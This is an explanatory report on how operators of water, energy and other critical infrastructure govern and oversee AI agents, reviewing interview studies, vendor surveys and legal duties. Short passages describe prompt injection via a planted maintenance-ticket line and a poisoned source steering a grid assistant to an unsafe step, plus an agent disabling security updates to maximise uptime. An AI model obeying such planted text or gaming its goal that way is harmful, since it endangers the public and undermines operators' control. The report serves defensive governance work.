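# How operators of critical infrastructure govern and control AI agents: reported practices and the evidence for them

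## AI agents in critical infrastructure: the basic terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply a society's essential services, such as electricity, water, communications, transport and health care. The organisations that run these systems, called operators, have used automatic control for many years. Some are now adding AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools or controls, with limited human direction. Software that uses a forecast of tomorrow's water demand to choose and start a pump meets this definition, but software that only produces the forecast does not. Governing an agent means deciding who may deploy it, what it can access, how closely staff monitor it and how they switch it off.

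### Which services count

Governments mostly define critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, traces the American definition to a 2001 law. The definition covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; health care and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

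Australian law names 11 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)*, a guide from the country's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC). The overlap is large, but Australia has separate sectors for space technology and for higher education and research.

Deciding what is critical within a sector has proved harder. A US government inventory grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. US policy has since shifted some of its focus from protecting individual assets to keeping functions running. The label "critical infrastructure" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a given agent is, since it covers both a bank's customer-service agent and an agent at a dam.

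A hypothetical water utility with 200 pumping stations wants an agent to schedule its pumps to keep the tanks full enough and lower the electricity bill. The agent would decide when each pump starts and stops and how fast it runs. It would take about ten actions per station per day, or 2,000 a day across the network.

### Office systems, control systems and the layers between them

Each pump in that network belongs to a control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank. A controller, typically a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, compares the reading with a target (the set point) and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. One cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from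 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles office functions such as email, billing and customer records. The two increasingly share computers and network protocols, but the first priority in OT is human safety, followed by protection of the process, while office IT puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. Staff can usually restart an office server that hangs, but restarting a controller may interrupt the process it runs.

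A utility with scattered stations connects them through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The system's control centre polls the stations at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples), shows the readings to control-room staff and sends out new set points.

Engineers commonly draw the whole arrangement as a stack called the Purdue model, with physical equipment at the bottom and business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA and eight other agencies, also uses the model to show where AI fits. The water-utility column below applies the model to the invented case.

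| Purdue level | What sits there | In the water utility | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Tank-level sensors, pump motors | Data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The controller at one station | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
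| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator displays | The screens from which staff run the pumps | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings | Years of flow and pressure records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Billing, work orders, energy purchasing | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of OT data |

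According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially with data that the operator exports from the OT network. CISA's map includes both established and potential uses and gives no counts, so it does not show how common these uses are.

An agent's position on the network is also only a rough guide to the effects it can have. An agent on the business network can, in effect, control a pump if it can write set points to the SCADA system. Even an assistant with no such access can affect equipment through a person. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical electricity-grid assistant that reads engineering manuals, supplier advisories and incident tickets. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant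 recommends an unsafe but plausible switching step, and someone under time pressure carries it out.

### Language-model agents and learned controllers

A language-model agent is an AI agent whose decisions come from a large language model. The model itself only produces text, which the software around it turns into actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies, describes the usual parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the privileges that let the agent act on other systems.

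Suppose a trigger, such as the clock reaching 18:00, starts a run of the water utility's pump scheduler. The surrounding software sends the model a goal, the current tank levels and a description of each tool it can call. The model's first output might be a request for tomorrow's electricity prices. The software fetches the prices and adds them to the model's input, the model produces its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model calls the tool that writes a schedule to the SCADA system. Memory carries notes from one run to the next, for example that the pump at one station trips if it starts twice within an hour.

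Each of these parts affects how well an operator can control the agent. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA points out. The same inputs can therefore produce different schedules, and one good test run is little evidence that the next will be good. Outside data makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text planted in material that a language model reads, such as a line in a maintenance ticket, is treated by the model as an instruction. The agent's tools and privileges together determine how much it can do if it is mistaken or manipulated, so security specialists insist on least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its current task needs.

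A learned controller is an AI agent trained to set the controls of one physical process. The training usually happens in a simulator and often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself towards actions that score better. For the water utility, a learned controller would take in tank levels, flows, prices and the hour of the day, and set pump speeds. It is not a language model and does not read maintenance tickets, so nobody can hide an instruction for it in one. It also cannot send an email or delete a file. But false sensor readings directly affect its output, and it can lose accuracy when conditions move away from its training data. Engineers call this loss of accuracy drift.

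A learned controller's narrow output makes it easier to constrain. Engineers define an operating envelope, the range of process values within which equipment may safely run, and a simple program can reject any pump speed outside it. The same check works on a language-model agent that only sets pump speeds, but no single numerical range covers what the agent might do if it also has access to email, work orders and a purchasing system.

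Both kinds can pursue a badly stated goal too literally. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Similarly, a learned controller rewarded only for using cheap electricity could run the tanks too low.

It is often unclear whether reports of "autonomous AI" in industry refer to language-model agents or learned controllers. CISA's definition of an AI agent covers both, while ASD's ACSC concentrates on agents that run on language models. The phrase could also cover ordinary automation, since programmable logic controllers have long run small installations with hardly any human involvement. Some products will combine the two kinds of AI, using a language model to read tickets and a learned controller to set the pumps. The distinction matters most when an operator wants to rely on someone else's results, because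 a learned controller's good record on one process is very weak evidence that a language-model agent will handle work orders safely.

### Human approval, human supervision and closed-loop control

Human approval, often called "human in the loop" in industry writing, means that a person must authorise an action before the system carries it out. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In closed-loop control, the system's output changes the equipment directly, without a person carrying out the step.

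Approval and supervision describe a person's authority, whereas closed-loop control describes the path from software to equipment, so an operator can combine them. A shift supervisor at the water utility might approve tomorrow's whole schedule at 18:00, after which software starts and stops the pumps for 24 hours. That is human approval of the plan and closed-loop control of the pumps. If staff read the schedule and key in each change themselves, the loop stays open. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" in an older sense, for any system that feeds its output back into its input to hold a target. A plain tank-level controller qualifies, with no AI anywhere near it.)

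"Human in the loop" is used for different arrangements. NIST applies it to monitoring systems in which a sensor reports a forced door and a guard goes to look. CISA applies it to recommendations that pass through an operator's normal change process, but also to safety thresholds that bring a person in once an AI system is already changing control logic. The threshold arrangement is closer to supervision. An operator that claims to have a human in the loop should be able to say whether any action takes effect before a person approves it.

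The speed of a process partly determines whether a person can approve each action. Nobody can approve corrections in a control loop that cycles every few milliseconds, and NIST accepts that automatic controllers may be necessary where people cannot meet the timing reliably. A pump schedule leaves minutes or hours for approval. Supervision also takes time, and CISA warns that problems with an AI system that acts directly on a process can escalate before staff notice them.

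### What makes the setting difficult

Many OT processes run continuously. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, according to NIST, yet high availability also requires exhaustive testing before anything new is deployed. Thapa and colleagues say that AI-security research typically assumes repeatable offline experiments and controllable test conditions, whereas operators have limited testing windows and only a partial view of their own systems. Operators can avoid an outage by running a parallel trial, in which the agent receives live data but cannot act, and comparing its choices with those of staff. Such a trial cannot show how the equipment would have responded to the agent's choices, because they were never carried out.

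NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for typical IT. Older devices may lack encryption, password protection or error logging, and may not have enough memory to add them. A utility that wants a record of every command its agent sends may therefore be unable to get one from the controller that receives them. Support often comes from a single supplier, which may withdraw it if the operator installs other companies' software without its consent.

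Failures in operational technology (OT) can burst a water main, injure people or release hazardous material. Staff can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot undo physical harm that way.

Failures also spread from one service to another. NIST traces one possible chain that begins with a fault in the microwave link of a power grid's SCADA system. Staff can no longer monitor or control part of the grid, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance leads to a wide blackout that can stop water treatment, refineries and pipelines. CISC lists similar effects of a prolonged energy failure, including disruption to medical supplies and traffic management.

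AI may add new routes for a compromise to spread. Thapa and colleagues argue that if several operators depend on the same language model, one compromise could reach all of them at once, including operators with no physical connection to each other. The argument is plausible, but Thapa and colleagues call the empirical record sparse. Their review included 157 sources on new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 on spread between systems.

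### Three kinds of evidence

Reported practice is what an operator or its staff say they do, in an interview, survey or case study. It is the best source on how organisations actually operate, but it is incomplete. People may describe the policy and leave out the workarounds. Managers also cannot report shadow AI (AI used inside an organisation without its approval or assessment) that they have not discovered.

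Recommended practice is what a regulator, security agency or standards body says operators should do. One example is the advice from ASD's ACSC to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Such advice draws on broad experience, but it can come before there is proof that it works. For instance, CISA encourages operators to explore tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether those tools would be adequate for OT.

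Demonstrated effect requires a measurement, from a trial, test or incident record, showing that a control changed the outcome. Assurance is evidence, open to inspection, that a system does what it should and stays within its limits, and it ultimately rests on demonstrated effect. At the water utility, a manager's statement that staff check every pump schedule is reported practice, and an agency's instruction to check them is recommended practice. To demonstrate an effect, the utility could slip 50 faulty schedules into the approval queue and count how many its staff reject.

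## What operators say they have deployed

Most public information about AI agents in critical infrastructure is reported practice, gathered by researchers, trade bodies and survey companies. In interviews that ended in April 2026, senior staff at Australian operators said they knew of no unapproved agents. Companies that sell security software, however, describe agents as an ordinary part of business. These accounts seem to conflict partly because the interviews concerned AI that staff used without permission, while the vendors' surveys cover agents of any sort at many kinds of company.

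### Unapproved and approved agents at Australian operators

The most detailed study of operators themselves is CSIRO's *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 organisations. Ten of the organisations provide water and sewerage services, ten work in energy and seven in communications. Thirteen are public bodies, ten are private companies, and the other four are public-private or not-for-profit. Twenty-two have between 101 and 5,000 employees, two have more, and three have 100 or fewer.

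Of the 32 interviewees, 25 were executives, senior managers or heads of digital, data or AI work, and only one worked in security and risk. The team chose senior people because it believed they could see how informal AI use interacts with an organisation's controls and legal duties. It recruited them through industry and government networks and did not pay them.

Two researchers conducted each 45- to 60-minute interview by video between December 2025 and April 2026. Three researchers coded the first six transcripts together to agree on themes, then coded the rest independently and discussed their differences. They chose not to publish how many participants raised each theme because they thought counts would suggest more precision than the sample can support and might reveal sensitive patterns in how operators protect themselves. They therefore often write "several participants" where a number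 would have been more useful.

Participants consistently said they were not aware of staff using AI agents without approval. At all but one organisation, they reported unapproved use of public AI tools, but they described people typing questions into chatbots. One participant said, "I don't believe we have any shadow agentic AI." Another, asked about platforms for building agents, said "we're not seeing any of that at all".

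The leaders' answers are decent evidence that unapproved agents were not common enough to have caused visible trouble by April 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none. The same interviews suggest that leaders do not hear of everything. One participant described staff who built their own document-search systems using language models, which management discovered only when the staff wanted to share them. Others said that administrators could install whatever they liked. Someone could build a small agent in the same way, and nobody interviewed the close colleagues who would be most likely to know about it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may under-represent local front-line practice.

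Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe formal adoption of AI agents in critical infrastructure as cautious and tightly controlled. This is a premise of their study rather than an interview finding, and they support it by citing government guidance and a review of Australian law. They do not count the agents that operators have approved. A few details from participants fit the premise. The approved tool they mentioned most often was Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and at least one operator had switched off the agent functions in its tools while keeping the core features. The operator's decision is more informative than a general statement about caution because it had agents available and chose not to use them.

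The gap exists partly because the appendix includes only the interview questions relevant to unapproved use. The interviews were part of a wider study of how operators adopt and govern advanced AI, so CSIRO may well have answers about approved deployments that it has not yet published.

The study also concerned "frontier AI", meaning advanced general-purpose systems such as large language models. That definition excludes learned controllers, so a water utility could have run one for years and still truthfully told the interviewers that it had no agents of the kind they were asking about.

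A companion survey, CSIRO's *Have your say*, asks senior leaders in sectors including water, health, energy, communications, transport and banking what AI systems they have in place, what they plan next, how common unapproved use is and how prepared they feel. The UK government's AI Security Institute supports both the survey and the interviews through the same fund. No results appear to be public yet. The survey will cover more sectors than the interviews, but its respondents will again be leaders who chose to take part, so it will probably also miss what junior staff do.

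Thapa and colleagues, members of the same CSIRO team, have also written that operators are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance practices are maturing, a claim they base on earlier literature. Adoption can be cautious and still outpace assurance, as it would if the water utility approved a single agent this year but had no method for testing it.

### How far deployed agents act on their own

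The best available source on what approved agents do once they are running covers industry in general. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews and an online survey of people who build language-model agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The researchers, mostly from US universities with co-authors at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, interviewed 20 development teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen teams had an agent in full production and six had one in a pilot with real users. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the researchers based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

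The survey's main finding is that deployed agents do fairly little before a person steps in. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps first, and 47% said fewer than five. A step is roughly one cycle of model output and tool call. Research prototypes in the same survey ran for considerably longer. The interviewed teams gave several reasons for the limits, including that the tasks are difficult and that models produce unpredictable plans.

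With only 60 answers, random sampling alone would leave about 12 percentage points of uncertainty on either side of the 68%. A bigger problem for an infrastructure operator is that the number of steps is a poor measure of the possible damage. The water utility's pump scheduler could set about 2,000 pump actions in four steps: reading the tank levels, fetching electricity prices, running a forecast and writing tomorrow's schedule. Four steps would put it well within the survey's most cautious group.

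The kind of freedom an agent has probably matters more than the number of steps, and the interviews are more useful than the survey for understanding it. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had built their agents around a fixed workflow. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated test environment with automatic checks on the results. Another team's agent investigates software incidents with read-only access and writes a bug report, and engineers decide what to do about it.

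Pan and colleagues also asked how teams judge whether an agent's output is right. Of the 31 respondents, who could choose several methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used a second language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Human checking includes experts who review outputs during development as well as staff who check them in live use. Some of those agents may act before their work is reviewed, so the 74% should not be read as the share of agents that need human approval.

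Formal testing was less common. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with known correct answers. Instead, they compared versions with live users, collected feedback and monitored the system in production. These methods may be reasonable for an agent that answers questions about holiday leave, but they are poorly suited to one that controls a pumping network, because operators might not discover a fault until a water main bursts.

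These agents also work slowly enough for people to be involved. About two-thirds of the respondents who answered a question on speed could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work while staff did something else. These figures give no evidence of agents inside control loops that cycle in milliseconds.

The reasons for restraint may not apply to infrastructure. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams said they prioritized quality and correctness over security, and got much of their security indirectly, for example by giving agents read-only access. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Staff at a regulated utility would presumably rank these priorities differently,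 but the study did not survey them on this.

The sample is not mainly from critical infrastructure. Respondents could name more than one field for their agent, and the most common were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%). Finance counts as critical infrastructure in the United States, and health care appears further down the list. But the team recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference on agents, an online course, a developers' meetup and professional networks, which are more likely to reach people who build agents than people who run infrastructure such as substations.

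The study also cannot show how common agents are. The researchers sought out deployed systems and excluded the other survey responses from their main analysis, so it covers few abandoned projects. They say the results are not fixed estimates of prevalence.

Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies that sell products in this market supported the research with gifts. The funding is less likely to have shaped the main result, because short runs and constant human checking do not obviously help to sell those products. The data are also ageing. Ten of the interviewed teams named the models they used, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced these. Teams may now allow longer runs, but several had limited their agents because they could not verify the output, and a more capable model does not by itself solve that problem.

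*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in American health care, conducted in the second half of 2025. Nearly all of them likewise said that current systems need continuing human oversight. So where researchers have asked in detail, they have mostly found agents with narrow tasks and close human supervision. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for agents at power and water companies, but no one has yet measured it.

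### What security executives report

The Internet Security Alliance, an American industry association, asked leading security professionals from defence, energy, health care, financial services and IT to analyse the challenges AI is creating in their sectors, according to its president, Clinton. The association then put the five resulting reviews into AI tools, which identified eight findings common to all five.

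In August 2026 Clinton summarised those findings, reporting that adoption is outpacing governance in every sector, even at the most capable organisations. One sector described a mature, well-funded programme with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI, but said adoption had still moved faster than the programme. Clinton also reported that agents need different governance from earlier analytical systems, which left people to take any action. All five sectors said annual assessments are too infrequent for systems that may gain new tools or change their behaviour between reviews.

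These are informed opinions from people with direct responsibility, but they contain little about what anyone has deployed. The reviews set out to identify gaps, and people asked about gaps will usually report some. Lovejoy (2026), who answered for the IT sector in July, was asked about the policy gaps and challenges that AI presents to privately owned infrastructure. She said that many operators have mature policies for identity, access and incident response, but that those policies assume human decision-makers and predictable software.

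Clinton puts a lot of weight on the agreement between the reviews because the five sectors share no regulator or threat model. The agreement may be weaker evidence than he suggests, since all five groups were contributing to the same project for the same association. An AI tool asked to find common ground may also leave out differences that a human reader would have kept, and Clinton mentions no human check on that step in his post.

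It also matters who spoke for each sector. The energy review, the Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), grew out of a presentation by a security executive at GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, wind turbines, nuclear plants and grid equipment, and manages tens of thousands of suppliers. An equipment maker has a valuable view of the industry, but a utility that buys a turbine with AI features may know far less about those features than the manufacturer does, and may worry about different things.

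The IT review has the most concrete example of practice. Its contributors told the Internet Security Alliance (2026) that they had to rewrite ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services, because no standard covered how to audit agents, give them identities or keep a catalogue of them. An organisation is unlikely to do this unless it has agents to manage, or at least firm plans for some. The defence review describes the new technology as already deployed, and the Internet Security Alliance ranks agents' use of tools first among its eight risk areas for that sector. Neither claim comes with a number of agents or a description of what they control.

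The association has a stake in the outcome. All five sectors prefer incentives and risk-based tiers to uniform mandates, and Clinton announced that the full results would go to a congressional briefing on 2 September. The defence review says the sector is "bullish on AI" and wants help adopting AI faster and more safely. The reported gaps are more believable than the policy preferences, because security executives gain little by admitting that their own governance has fallen behind.

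Smaller operators are mostly missing from this evidence. Clinton reports agreement across the sectors that mid-sized utilities, rural health providers and community banks face the same attackers as large companies but have far fewer staff. A 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, had already identified differences in operators' resources as a factor in AI adoption. A small utility might adopt agents late because it cannot afford them, or early because it cannot hire enough people. The CSIRO sample includes only three small organisations, too few to show which is more common.

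### Why vendor surveys make agents look common

Surveys from security companies, or carrying their branding, describe much more agent activity. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 people in cyber security, opens by stating that agents now modify records, create accounts and push code before any human reviews the action. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* covers a smaller survey of more than 160 security leaders worldwide by the security company NeuralTrust. The article describes agents as part of enterprise operations and reports that 73% of the security chiefs were very or critically concerned about the risks, while only 30% had mature safeguards.

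Different definitions explain much of the contrast with the interviews. Suppose the water utility pays for an office assistant with an agent-building feature that a few people have tried, and its website has a supplier's chatbot that can open a repair ticket. No AI system has any control over the pumps. The security manager can truthfully report in a survey that the organisation uses AI agents, and also tell an interviewer that no AI system changes pump settings without a person. Readers would learn almost nothing about the risk to the water supply from a headline based on the survey answer.

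Even specialists disagree about what "agent" means. Some of the developers whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed defined an agent by its ability to plan, use tools and break a task into parts. People closer to clinical work tended to mean software that carries out a workflow with fixed steps. One participant would not call most current systems in health care agents, and another called the term "kind of a buzzword". A survey that doesn't define the term will combine answers based on these different meanings.

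The surveys also differ in who responds. A survey of security professionals can draw on software firms, retailers and banks, where agents that edit code or answer customers are easy to deploy and their mistakes can often be reversed. Water and power companies may be a small part of the sample, and a single average doesn't show their results separately. Surveys of individuals can also count a large company several times if several of its staff reply, whereas the CSIRO team treated each organisation as one case. People who already work with agents are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about them.

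The 73% in the NeuralTrust survey measures concern rather than deployment. A security chief can be very worried about agents that the company has not bought yet, or that staff might be using in secret. The survey also sorts companies by maturity, with nearly half in the "Reactive" tier and fewer than 10% showing "Proactive" governance. NeuralTrust defined these tiers itself, so the result depends on where it set the boundaries between them.

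NeuralTrust has an interest in the gap between worry and protection because companies like it are paid to close it. One edition of the *AI Risk and Readiness Report* carries the branding of Netskope, whose software one of the Australian interviewees named as a way to detect AI use. Sponsorship can also set the tone of journalism. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and automation equipment, sponsored techpartner.news' *State of AI Report* on critical infrastructure. In that report, the chief information officer of the Australian energy company AGL says the company does not want to be "a fast follower in AI". He lists preventive maintenance, customer retention and better handling of customers' cases as uses. Any of these could involve an agent, but ordinary predictive software could also do them all.

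Vendor surveys may overstate how many agents operators have deployed because vendors have a commercial interest in the results, though that interest does not make the answers false. Interviews may understate the number, since a manager at a regulated utility has little to gain from telling a researcher about an agent that the regulator does not know about, even with a promise of anonymity. Nobody has yet asked the same organisations both sets of questions.

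To produce a usable figure, a survey should define an agent, count organisations, and separate live systems from experiments and office systems from those that can change equipment. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 86 of 306 responses (28%) clearly described a system in production or a pilot. Without asking about deployment stage, researchers could have reported all 306 responses as experiences with working agents.

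Some interview studies do not cover deployment. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked six German officials how their agencies supervise digital projects, to judge whether those arrangements could cope with agents. The table lists their paper with the other studies and surveys.

| Study | Who answered | When | About what |
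|---|---|---|---|
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | 32 senior staff at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators | December 2025 to April 2026 | Unapproved AI use and how operators control it |
| CSIRO, national survey | Senior leaders at Australian operators in several sectors | No results public yet | AI in place and planned, unapproved use, preparedness |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 development teams, plus survey responses on 86 deployed agents, in many industries | April to November 2025 | How teams build, limit and check agents |
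| Internet Security Alliance reviews, summarised by Clinton | Security executives from five US sectors | Summary published August 2026 | Security and policy gaps that AI creates |
| Aránguiz Dias and colleagues | 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in US health care | August to December 2025 | What "agentic" means, and how much autonomy systems have |
| Schmitz and colleagues | Six German public officials | June 2025 | Oversight of digital and AI projects |
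| Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 people in cyber security | 2026 edition | AI risk and readiness |
| NeuralTrust survey, reported by SecurityInfoWatch | More than 160 security leaders worldwide | 2026 edition | Concern about agents, and safeguards |

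## Legal duties and official guidance

Operators that use AI agents are bound by laws that mostly predate agents and mainly require them to manage risks and report incidents. Newer official advice on AI is much more specific, but it is voluntary. It may still influence enforcement, because a regulator deciding whether an operator's precautions were "appropriate" could reasonably consider what security agencies recommended at the time.

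### Australia's risk management duty

Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of covered assets must establish, maintain and comply with a risk management program. CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet for operators, explains how the Act applies to AI. The program must consider cyber and information security risks. Operators also need a process to minimise, mitigate or eliminate supply-chain hazards, presumably including those from the company that supplies an agent's language model. They must report cyber security incidents that have a relevant or significant impact, including those involving AI.

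The reporting duty may not cover every serious mistake by an agent. The Act defines a cyber security incident in terms of unauthorised access, modification or impairment. If the water utility's pump scheduler had permission to write a schedule and wrote a bad one, it is unclear whether the resulting flood would count as an incident.

Operators have broad discretion over how they manage hazards. CISC strongly encourages them to consider frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It also advises them not to rely on AI output for critical systems and to have a person oversee any decision that AI informs. The factsheet mixes this advice with the legal duties, so the two are easy to confuse. An operator could probably comply with the Act without approving every action an agent takes, provided its program dealt with the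 hazard another way.

### NIS2 and the UK and US rules

The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU's main cyber security law for essential services. It takes effect through each member state's own legislation. It requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including access control, supply-chain security and plans for handling incidents. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures. NIS2 has no separate rules for AI agents, so an agent falls under the same duties as the rest of an operator's network.

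The EU's NIS2 Directive requires an operator to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act. This could be difficult when an AI agent is involved, because the operator would need good records to tell within a day whether a prompt injection misled the agent or the agent made a mistake.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring more companies, including large providers of managed IT services, under these rules.

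Binding US rules vary by sector and state. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must meet mandatory standards on electronic access, configuration changes and incident reporting. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems and review the assessment every five years. Neither set of rules was written for AI agents. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does cover AI control. If AI wholly or partly controls a critical facility, the operator must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. This duty starts after deployment, so it is not a condition for deploying an agent.

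### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six such uses in critical infrastructure: AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that answers billing questions for a water company is not on this list, even though the company runs critical infrastructure.

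"Safety component" is the difficult term, and the EU changed its definition in July 2026. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify.

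A pump scheduler sold only to reduce electricity bills would therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk class, while a system sold to stop pipes reaching a dangerous pressure would seem to fall inside it, even though both might control the same pumps. The water utility's scheduler is harder to classify because it has to keep the tanks full enough as well as save money. If part of the stored water is a reserve for firefighting, the scheduler's purpose is arguably not "solely" optimisation.

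*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes safety components under the 2024 Act as those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt infrastructure. A scheduler that could empty a town's tanks fits that description, however it is marketed. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so an operator with a borderline system should not rely on it alone.

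The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, so human involvement does not change the classification. Splitting an agent into small modules may not change it either, because the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

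The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. A program that only sorts incoming maintenance tickets into categories might be exempt. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), it would lose the exemption if it were part of an agentic system that used the tickets to prevent dangerous pressures. The Commission also considers that a system recommending a specific decision does more than preparatory work. The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, and states that it is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

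### What deployers must do, and from when

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the high-risk rules for these infrastructure uses apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Union said it changed the timetable because technical standards were late and national assessment bodies were slow to be set up. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the changes as affecting both the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them.

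A utility that buys a high-risk agent will usually be a deployer. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. Deployers that have reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

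Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not ban fully automated operation. Where relevant, it requires that the system have built-in limits it cannot override and that it respond to its human operator.

Under Article 25, an operator that changes the intended purpose of an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes a provider, even if it did not build the model. This is fairly easy to do by accident with a general-purpose agent. A utility might buy an office agent to summarise reports, then connect it to pressure alarms and tell it to prevent bursts. The utility would then take on the provider's much longer list of duties.

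The European Union's 2024 AI Act required all deployers, whatever the risk class of their systems, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The EU has since weakened this duty, partly because smaller companies found it burdensome, and now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy.

### The December 2025 principles for operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published principles for AI in operational technology (OT). BP, five technology and security companies, and unnamed Australian operators contributed. The document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies state that every action in it is voluntary.

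The joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular OT use is justified, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. NSA (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, summarises the second principle as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs.

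The agencies illustrate that check with a hypothetical operator that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a system, the operator sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and requires that false alarms be rare. Nobody has shown that these targets are achievable, but setting them in advance would at least help the operator judge whether the system was worth keeping.

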